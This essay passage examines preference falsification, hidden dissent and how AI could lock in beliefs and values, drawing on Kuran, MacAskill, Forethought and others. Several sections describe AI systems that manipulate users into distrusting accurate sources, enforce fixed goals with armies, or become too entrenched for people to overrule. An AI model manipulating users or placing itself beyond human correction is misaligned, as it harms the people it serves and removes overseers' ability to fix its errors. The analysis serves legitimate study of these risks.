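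People can also misjudge general support for an idea without misjudging every related attitude. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* asked male and female students at King Saud University in Riyadh six questions. The students also largely underestimated support for women working, but their answers to three questions about the effect on the family followed markedly different patterns. A campaign that corrected beliefs about support for women working might leave worries about the family unchanged.

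People who fear exposure may not answer honestly even in an anonymous questionnaire. A *list experiment* gives them more protection. Respondents see a list of statements and say how many they agree with, but not which ones. Half see four harmless statements, and the other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the official doctrine". If the averages are 2.0 and 2.5, about 50 per cent of people support the doctrine, though the researchers can't tell which people. If 80 per cent express support when asked directly, about 30 per cent are probably hiding their view.

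This protection makes the estimate less precise. With 500 people in each half, and answers that typically vary by about one statement, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points, compared with about 3 for asking 1,000 people directly. The method also fails to protect someone who agrees with all five statements, since an answer of five reveals her view. It measures how many people disagree in private, but not how many others each of them would need to see disagree openly before doing the same. If everyone would need to see many others do so first, even a large hidden majority may stay silent.

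Secret ballots can reveal hidden views too, and they let people act on what they learn. But a ballot corrects a false consensus only if it offers a real choice on the subject. Voters can't reject an accepted view if every party is afraid to oppose it. Even if one party does oppose it, a vote for that party usually reflects its positions on many other issues.

### From unspoken to unthought

Hidden dissent makes a lock-in soft, because people only have to discover that they agree with one another to reverse it. But the dissent may not last. Kuran (1993), in *The Unthinkable and the Unthought*, argues that beliefs people treat as unthinkable tend to disappear until eventually nobody in the society thinks them.

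He identifies two ways this happens. Within a generation, people rely on *social proof*, judging what is true by what others appear to believe. If doubters pretend to agree, others take their agreement as evidence. Between generations, people tend not to think about matters their forebears treated as settled. Parents who dislike an institution but never criticise it bring up children who have heard only the case in its favour and so support it sincerely.

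Kuran also distinguishes "hard" beliefs, which rest on direct observation, inference and analysis, from "soft" beliefs, which rest only on social proof. His terms describe what a belief is based on, whereas soft and hard lock-in describe whether a society could reverse it. His soft beliefs are the ones most at risk of hard lock-in. Someone whose crops fail every year under an official farming method has a reason to doubt it however much others praise it in public, but someone who knows about the distant past only from what others say has no such reason to doubt them.

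In the group of ten, replacing one silent doubter with a sincere believer is enough to prevent the cascade. Suppose one of the two people with a threshold of 20 dies, and a believer who would never speak out takes her place. Opposition is still 10 per cent, so nothing appears to have changed. But if the other person's threshold then falls from 20 to 10, opposition rises only to 20 per cent, because the next person is waiting for 30.

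Under the working definition, such a society may have moved from soft to hard lock-in without any change in what people say or do in public. Organised dissent can no longer reveal a hidden majority, because there isn't one. New evidence could still undo the belief, but somebody has to think to look for it. Ideas from outside the society can also help. Public criticism of the caste system spread in nineteenth-century India after growing numbers of Indians learned of European egalitarian movements. Kuran argues that before then, people who privately wanted reform couldn't find one another, and many others had come to believe sincerely in the doctrine of karma, which explains a person's caste by their conduct in earlier lives.

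### Beliefs that survived in hiding

Some hidden beliefs last far longer than this account might suggest. France banned Protestantism in most of the country in 1685. Many Protestants emigrated, and those who stayed officially became Catholics, which let them marry legally and have legitimate children. Many continued to practise their old religion in private. France still had Protestants in 1787, 102 years after the ban, when the state allowed them to marry legally as Protestants.

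French Protestants had relied on a secret network of congregations throughout France rather than on silent conviction. The network had its own clergy, who eventually all trained abroad. Some nobles worshipped in the chapels of Scandinavian embassies, which Catholic officials knowingly ignored. Protestants misrepresented their beliefs to the authorities but not to one another, and their children heard both what was said in public and what was said in private.

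Shia Muslims living under hostile Sunni rulers had a doctrine called *taqiyya*, which allowed them to conceal their faith when in danger, provided that they remained devoted to it in private and intended to practise openly once the danger had passed. The faith survived, but the doctrine also became an excuse for political passivity. People can therefore keep a belief for centuries and still lose the habit of acting on it.

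Whether private doubt survives depends mainly on how reliably people pass on what they can't say in public. Suppose half of one generation privately doubts a doctrine, and children can acquire the doubt only from their parents. If doubting parents pass it on half the time, 3 per cent of people still have the doubt after four generations, or roughly a century. If they pass it on 95 per cent of the time, 41 per cent do. Unspoken doubt is therefore likely to disappear only where people are afraid to speak even at home, or where nobody considers the subject worth mentioning there.

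These examples may make hidden beliefs seem more durable than they are. Historians know about the French Protestants partly because they reappeared. A belief that died out silently would have left much less evidence, and nobody would have been looking for it.

### Conversations with a chatbot

Kuran developed his theory long before chatbots existed, so applying it to them is inference. Someone afraid to discuss a forbidden idea with her neighbours might discuss it with a chatbot, which could keep the idea from becoming unthought. But her neighbours would learn nothing from the conversation, so it wouldn't bring any of them closer to speaking out. If she suspected that her employer or government could read the conversation, she would have reason to falsify her views to the chatbot too.

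An AI system that changed people's private views, rather than just what they say in public, would leave no hidden dissent to cause a sudden reversal. The persuasion experiments described earlier don't show whether years of regular use could change private views in this way.

### Whether the dissent was there beforehand

The most serious objection to Kuran's theory is that people often identify hidden dissent only after a reversal. A historian can explain a consensus that collapsed by saying that many people had secretly opposed it, and one that survived by saying that few did or that the dissenters' thresholds for speaking out were too high. Unless somebody measures private opinion beforehand, the theory can fit either outcome.

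A sudden reversal doesn't prove hidden dissent. If n is 0 in the formula above, so that nobody minds saying what she doesn't believe, everyone's threshold is 50 per cent, and the whole population would switch at that point whatever people privately thought. The economist Gordon Tullock proposed a theory of revolution in which private views play no part. Kuran objects that some of the Shah's supporters held out at great risk even after he had fallen. This shows that private conviction mattered to some people, but not how many had secretly opposed the Shah.

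What people say after a reversal is weak evidence of what they believed before it, because the reversal gives them a new reason to misrepresent their views. Former supporters of the old order may claim that they were only pretending. Even after ordinary elections, more people say they voted for the winner than actually did. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes recent conversations in which people told him that they had never liked diversity programmes but couldn't say so until now. Some were presumably telling the truth, but someone who had changed her mind last month could say the same thing.

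Records from before the reversal are more convincing, and some exist for Eastern Europe. Communist parties ran confidential opinion surveys, which showed more doubt than people expressed in public and a steep loss of faith after 1985. Every issue of the Czechoslovak government's bulletin on public opinion included a reminder to researchers not to show it even to friends, according to a source cited in *Now Out of Never*. The rulers therefore had some evidence of hidden dissent that the dissenters themselves lacked, but the surveys did not show when a collapse would come.

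Kuran proposes measuring a society's *revolutionary potential*, which is the size of the possible shift in public opinion minus the push needed to start it. In the group of ten, opposition could jump by 80 percentage points after a push of about 10, so the potential is about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the mostly loyal group, it is 0. He acknowledges that publishing such a figure could prompt the government to prevent a revolution, or could itself start one. Similarly, though on a smaller scale, telling men in the Saudi experiment what others privately thought changed what they did.

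### What replaces the old consensus

A cascade can overturn a consensus without making people any freer to disagree. In the group of ten, the nine who end up in opposition include some who preferred the old view and spoke out only because nearly everyone else had, so the new consensus hides dissent just as the old one did.

Kuran uses hidden dissent to explain why revolutionary governments so often turn on their own supporters. The new leaders have just seen how quickly apparent loyalty can disappear, and they know that many who marched with them may have wanted something else. The crowds that brought down the Shah of Iran included clerics, communists, industrialists and Westernised intellectuals. The Islamic government that followed executed or imprisoned thousands of people who had risked their lives in the demonstrations. It also closed the universities for two years while professors redesigned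 their courses, and made criticising Islam a punishable offence.

Khomeini began his campaign by declaring that the time for taqiyya was over and that people should proclaim what they believed. The state he founded required women to cover their hair, and millions did so against their will.

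## From settled beliefs to permanent values

Iran's government used force because millions of people wanted something other than what it required. A state whose citizens sincerely shared its values would need far less force and have no hidden majority to fear. *Value lock-in* is a lasting reduction in the range of values that powerful actors might come to hold. The philosopher William MacAskill discusses it in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), comparing society to hot glass that people can still shape but that may cool and set. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) quotes the passage and calls it contentious to claim that history follows this pattern of early flexibility and later rigidity.

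### An argument in five premises

A society might reach value lock-in by way of its beliefs, without anyone forcing it to. The argument runs as follows.

1. What people value depends partly on what they believe about the world and on how they reflect on it.
2. AI systems increasingly supply both the facts and some of the reflection.
3. This could stabilise the views people already hold.
4. The forces that used to upset settled values could weaken.
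5. Advanced AI could then preserve the remaining values for a very long time.
6. So a society could end up with permanent values that nobody forced on it.

There is evidence for the first two premises and a little for the third. The fourth and fifth concern systems that nobody has built yet, so they rest on reasoning about what such systems could do. Premises 3 to 5 each say only that something could happen, so the conclusion is also only a possibility, and it requires all three to come true in the same society.

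### How far values follow facts

Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, uses this example to show that much moral disagreement is really about facts. If one of them learned she was wrong about the consequences, she would change her mind about the law. The Saudi men who learned how many others supported women's work also behaved differently afterwards, although the fact they learned was about other people's opinions.

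But values also change for reasons that have little to do with evidence. Polygamy was a defining feature of the Mormon Church until the US government put the Church under intense pressure. In 1890, the Church's president announced a divine revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Many countries gave up slavery under pressure from Britain. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's book on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that expert deliberation has done much to change values so far.

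The first premise is therefore true, but the word "partly" limits what follows from it. If most changes in values come from pressure, trade or new ways of making a living, those causes would still operate even if an AI system supplied everyone's facts and arguments.

### Who decides what a word means

Many people already take answers from AI systems, so the second premise's claim about facts needs little more support. Reflection is harder to observe, but part of it is deciding how a word such as "harmful" or "fair" applies to a case. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) collects examples of people leaving such decisions to language models. To comply with a law against library books that depict "sex acts", a school district in Iowa asked ChatGPT in 2023 to screen its catalogue instead of having staff review each book. Online platforms use models to decide what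 counts as hate speech, and some judges have consulted models about the ordinary meaning of legal terms.

When a model picks one of several legitimate meanings of a term, it can start what Gur-Arieh and colleagues call *interpretive lock-in*, in which an early reading of a contested concept becomes the default. Suppose a social scientist has a model label a million posts as toxic or not. If other researchers treat the labels as correct and build on them, anyone who later wants to argue about what "toxic" should mean has to challenge all the work that depends on the first reading.

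Courts face a similar problem, because a precedent constrains later courts. But while a chatbot usually just answers the question, judges can avoid settling too much too early by ruling narrowly on the dispute before them, or by declining to decide while the wider argument is still going on.

Interpretive lock-in is the clearest link between fixed beliefs and fixed values. An interpretation of "toxic", for example, looks like a description but contains a judgement about what people should tolerate, so observation alone cannot settle it. However, Gur-Arieh and colleagues' account is conceptual, and its examples show that models settle what words mean, but not how long those meanings last or how hard they would be to replace.

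Models also differ in how they interpret contested terms. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite an experiment by He and colleagues in which several models applied the AI company Anthropic's written principles to the same scenarios. The models' judgements about what would benefit humanity differed in 85 per cent of the scenarios. Such differences help keep a question open only if someone sees them, and an institution that uses one model will not see them.

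### Rival groups, each with its own AI

AI could also stabilise people's views without making everyone agree. *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In*, which Gooen (2025) labels speculative fiction, describes a near future in which each political camp relies on its own reasoning system. The most accurate system is slow, expensive and unpleasant to talk to, and a rival system has become very good at making its own users distrust the accurate one.

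The systems bet against one another on behalf of their users. At first, the accurate one wins money. Then the others come to agree with it about precise, near-term facts and develop worldviews in which the remaining bets are irrelevant or impossible to settle. They compete hardest for people who haven't yet chosen a system, since committed users are harder to convert. Eventually most people with money are firmly committed to one system and leave more and more decisions to it.

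In this story, people keep correcting small errors while they lose the ability to correct large ones. A test of forecasting accuracy would show steady improvement. The society never reaches a shared belief, but its values still lock in, because only a handful still have any power behind them and those no longer change.

Gooen leaves open how much accuracy would help a system persuade people. The experiments in which chatbots reduced belief in conspiracy theories suggest that evidence can persuade even committed believers. But researchers chose the system those participants talked to. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that politicians choose advisers who broadly share their outlook, and ask them how to act on it rather than whether it is mistaken. Many people might choose an AI adviser the same way.

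### Whether reflection leads to the same place

The third premise would be wrong if AI helped people think well enough to replace their present views with more accurate ones. Future systems might be more open-minded and less biased than the wisest people today, and could help each person explore where their values lead. If careful reflection led everyone to similar conclusions, a society's starting views would matter much less.

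Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that it would. They argue that people now agree on goods such as health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. A society with plenty of both would have to decide what to use them for, and someone who wants the greatest possible pleasure would want a very different world from someone who wants people's preferences satisfied. They also compare reflection to walking. Two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

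The comparison assumes that the walkers have no common destination. If they had one, they would get closer together as they walked, and it is disputed whether ethics has such a destination. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore consider both possibilities. If there are objective moral truths, people may find them so strange that they refuse to act on them, or avoid learning them. If there are none, people with different starting points have little reason to eventually agree.

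However, their standard for agreement is very demanding. They ask whether people would agree closely enough, even about which experiences are best, to achieve most of the value a future could have. Much rougher agreement, such as that nobody should own slaves, would rule out some of the worst values a society could lock in. Reflection could therefore protect against gross errors even if it never settled the finer questions. But it can do this only for people who reflect, and Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that most people today would reject the idea or expect reflection to leave their views unchanged.

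### Four forces that used to upset settled values

Many rulers have wanted their values to last forever, but none has succeeded. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Forethought's Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman examine four reasons why states have been unstable and ask whether each would still apply after artificial general intelligence is developed.

The first is foreign intervention, which ended Hitler's Reich and the Aztec empire, which had lasted about a century. Intervention can also work without conquest. Japan almost completely suppressed the use of guns while it was isolated, then rearmed after an American fleet visited in 1853. A world government would face no such outside pressure.

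Ageing and death also bring change, because new leaders and generations eventually replace old ones. The size of this effect is uncertain. Caplan's account of the communist states implies a large effect, but Forethought also cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that, without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. Medicine might one day stop people ageing, and an AI system stored in several places need never die.

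Longer lives could also make some beliefs easier to reverse. In Peterson's model of knowledge collapse and in Kuran's account of unthinkable ideas, a view disappears when a new generation grows up without it. People who lived for a thousand years would still remember the alternatives, though they might also have suppressed them.

New technology and new ways of organising society can favour new values. Farming brought people together in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy over equality, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. This source of change would end if a society reached *technological maturity*, the point at which it has invented every major technology. In the nearer term, AI seems more likely to speed up such change. Forethought argues that the turmoil could give leaders a reason to invest in stability, since they would otherwise risk losing power within their lifetimes.

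Finally, a government may face internal rebellion. Rebels often need soldiers or police to join them or stand aside, as the troops in Petrograd did in 1917. A government whose army consisted of *aligned* AI systems, which pursue the goals their makers intended, would not have that weakness. It could also afford to watch everybody. Forethought estimates that in 2022, computing power at least comparable to a human brain's cost about $10 an hour to rent. Using that much computing power to watch one person around the clock would have cost about $88,000 a year, but the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 each decade.

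Forethought doesn't claim that the list is complete. It argues that past instability is weak evidence about a future without the causes of that instability. This is only a reason not to rule out stability, and no existing society has yet escaped all four forces.

### Competition as a source of change

Hanson objects that even immortal things change their values. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, but their values shift considerably. People's values change during their lives, and software that could in principle run forever needs constant repair. These examples show that immortality isn't enough to make values permanent. They are less effective against *AGI and Lock-in*, which Forethought published after Hanson's review, because the paper's argument involves restoring earlier minds from backups when values start to change, and a city can't do that with its founders.

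He also expects competition to continue, since a world of immortals could still contain many rivals. Holden Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, agrees that competition seems to be the source of change technology is least likely to remove. It could still end if the first group to build very advanced AI got so far ahead that nobody could challenge it, if rival powers agreed on a permanent division of territory, or if settlements in space turned out to be much easier to defend than to attack.

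Competition keeps values moving, but it doesn't necessarily keep the outcome open. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) gives a mathematical example. In its model, some people are willing to cooperate if others do, and a moral AI makes cooperation safe by restricting what its user can do. Selfish people then do better materially, so they become more common, until nobody has a reason to adopt the AI. The population's values have changed, but in a direction that an observer could have predicted. (The result depends on whom people have to deal with. If they can refuse to interact, the AI can sustain cooperation without putting cooperative people at a disadvantage, although other outcomes still favour the selfish.)

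Karnofsky describes a similar possibility on a much larger scale, in which military competition fills the galaxy with whichever beings are most productive and aggressive. Values would converge because beings with other values had lost, and no ruler would have chosen the result. This could also count as lock-in by Forethought's definition, which is based on how far uncertainty about the long run has fallen. Competition therefore counts more against the claim that somebody's present values will last than against the claim that the range of future values will shrink.

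### How to store a goal without errors

Any stored goal is data, and data decays. *Digital error correction* counters this by storing extra information that lets a computer detect and repair damage. In the simplest version, the computer keeps several copies and regularly resets each one to match the majority.

Suppose a single bit, a 0 or a 1, has a 1 per cent chance of flipping between checks. With three copies, the value is lost only if at least two flip, and the chance of that is about 0.03 per cent. With five copies, the chance of loss is about 0.001 per cent, and with seven about 0.00003 per cent. Every two extra copies cut the risk roughly thirtyfold, so a few dozen copies could protect the bit for a very long time. Other methods can do the same with less storage.

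The same idea protects calculations. A computer can run each step on several pieces of hardware and use the most common result. Forethought notes that the hardware needed to keep the error rate constant grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a calculation of a trillion steps needs about twice as much as one of a million. All this works only if errors are independent. A meteorite could destroy every copy inside a computer, so an institution would also keep copies in different parts of the world.

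An AI system might stop acting on a goal even if the goal is stored perfectly. To be useful, the system has to learn, and learning might change its values if they are mixed up with the rest of its thinking, as people's seem to be. Forethought suggests that an institution could regularly reset its systems to an earlier, well-tested version. For an important decision, it could start up fresh copies of the original system, explain the situation to each in a different way and have them discuss it. Systems that have learned little could also supervise those that have learned a lot. MacAskill compares consulting the original system to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of asking the Supreme Court.

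Some questions might still divide the copies, or lead the better-informed ones to conclusions that the original rejects. A cautious institution could then choose a safe compromise and stop its systems from considering the question again. In the extreme case, it would halt all philosophical progress. Values that made no sense on reflection could then last indefinitely, because nobody would reflect on them.

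### Restoring an original and testing a belief

Digital error correction treats any difference from the original as damage, but a society that corrects its beliefs has to treat some differences as discoveries. If a proofreader correctly made a new printing of the Chinese textbook match the old manuscript, she would restore the missing line about the Great Wall, and pupils would again learn something false.

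Suppose the founders of an institution want to protect every animal that can suffer, and believe that crabs can't. A century later, one of the institution's AI systems finds good evidence that crabs feel pain. The institution runs a thousand copies of its original system and asks them whether the newer system's values have drifted. The copies may well accept the discovery if the founders stored their general aim and the copies are free to study the evidence. But if the founders stored a list of protected animals, the copies will find that crabs aren't on it and recommend resetting the newer system.

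A vote among a thousand copies adds very little here, because the copies share any blind spot the original had, just as five fact-checkers do when they use the same model. The vote removes random errors but makes the founders' own mistake look like a unanimous finding.

Shared faults could also defeat the institution's purpose. An argument that exploited a weakness in the original system's reasoning might mislead every copy in the same way. The institution would then do something its founders never wanted, even though its stored goal was unchanged.

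One of Forethought's proposed checks, giving copies the same arguments in different orders, would help with both kinds of error correction. If the copies reach different verdicts, their reasoning is unreliable, whichever verdict is right. But Forethought acknowledges that its other methods would suppress changes that come from learning as well as accidental ones, and hopes that most institutions would want to allow changes that come from learning.

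### Stability that protects change

People who want to remain able to change their minds also have something to preserve, namely that ability. Forethought suggests that an institution could resist all change except from a few approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Karnofsky finds lock-in frightening by default but can imagine good forms of it, such as permanent protection of human rights.

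MacAskill's lock-in paradox is that some institutions and ideas have to be locked in to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. In passages that Hanson quotes, he proposes that humanity spend centuries, if necessary, debating what a good society would be before doing anything irreversible. He would also consider international limits on any one country's population, so that the strongest culture doesn't replace the others.

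Hanson thinks a central power strong enough to restrain competition between nations for centuries could also make their values permanent. He expects values to converge much faster under such a power than under competition. He suspects that many people favour regulation because they believe today's values are the best and fear that those values would lose out under competition.

His objection applies most strongly to whoever enforces the rules. A constitutional court can protect elections without deciding who wins them, and people can still amend the constitution or, in the worst case, ignore the court. An AI system with an army could enforce the same rule according to an early misreading, and nobody could overrule the system. The case for protective stability therefore depends on people keeping some way to correct the enforcer.

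### From feasible to likely

Forethought argues that lasting institutions are technically feasible, but says little about how likely they are. It assumes that an AI system can do any human task and that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up such an institution. Forethought considers its claims about storage and defence solid, but is less sure that designers could give AI systems the intended goals and keep those goals from drifting. It knows of no convincing objection to complete stability, but can't exclude every source of drift. It is most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a society could achieve this by stopping economic and technological progress.

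MacAskill goes further in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), arguing that events within our lifetimes are fairly likely to have lasting effects of this kind. He now prefers the term "path dependence", meaning that an outcome depends on earlier events and could easily have been different. In many of the cases that worry him, the people in power could change course but never do, whereas "lock-in" suggests that change is impossible.

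MacAskill calls part of his argument lock-in escape velocity. A government that has secured its power for ten years might use that time to secure the next twenty, then the next forty, so it wouldn't need to start with the means to last forever. Whether this works depends on how the risk of losing power changes from one stage to the next. If the risk stays at 10 per cent, the government has only a 35 per cent chance of surviving the first ten stages, or about 10,000 years, and it will eventually fall. If the risk starts at 10 per cent and halves at every stage, the government has an 81 per cent chance of never falling. MacAskill gives reasons why the risk might shrink, but nobody can measure by how much.

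He cites ideological purges as evidence that leaders would try. Between 1209 and 1229, a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. Such cases show that rulers want to fix other people's values and sometimes succeed. But these rulers did it by killing people, so the cases don't support the claim that values could become permanent without force.

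To explain how settled beliefs could become permanent values, MacAskill relies on technologies that don't exist yet. People may become able to alter their own beliefs precisely, and a religious believer might then choose to stay certain whatever the evidence. Others might fix their political loyalties in the same way because their friends expected it. Future societies may also be able to choose the preferences of the AI systems they create, and perhaps of their children. A dictator would not need to monitor his subjects if they had all been designed to approve of him.

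It is debatable whether this last case is free of force. Nobody threatens the subjects, but somebody else decided what they would want. A believer who makes her own faith unshakeable is a clearer example of lock-in without force, since she gives up error correction voluntarily. Her choice is also the most direct route from belief to permanence. If she lives for centuries and holds power, many other people will be subject to that choice.

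### Fixed beliefs with open values, and the reverse

A society's beliefs can be locked in while its values still change. Suppose a society permanently believes that a pesticide is harmless because everyone relies on the same faulty test. Its members may come to care much more about wildlife and less about cheap food, but they will keep spraying because they don't know that the pesticide kills birds. Moorhouse and MacAskill count false factual beliefs among the things that could keep well-meaning people from a good future. They also imagine ideas so contagious that anyone who considers them is likely to adopt them and then resist further change.

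Values could also be fixed while beliefs stay open. For example, Forethought thinks an AI system could preserve the goal of making sure that people revere a particular religion. Historians in such a society might be free to investigate the religion's origins, and might prove that its founding events never happened. The system could accept their findings and continue as before, because its goal doesn't depend on the history.

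*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a less exotic version. An AI system that governs from 2026 might give too little weight to the possibility that digital minds can suffer. By 2050, people may have recognised that this matters, but the system could be too entrenched to change. The scenario is conceptual, not a forecast from data, but it shows why open discussion alone might not be enough.

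The fifth premise could therefore produce value lock-in even if the first three were false. Evidence that AI leaves people's beliefs as varied as ever would count against the gradual, unforced route to lock-in, but not against the possibility that a group deliberately gives a powerful system a fixed goal. The society in the 2050 scenario still has people who look for evidence, share it and judge it correctly, but it no longer has any institution that can act on what they find.
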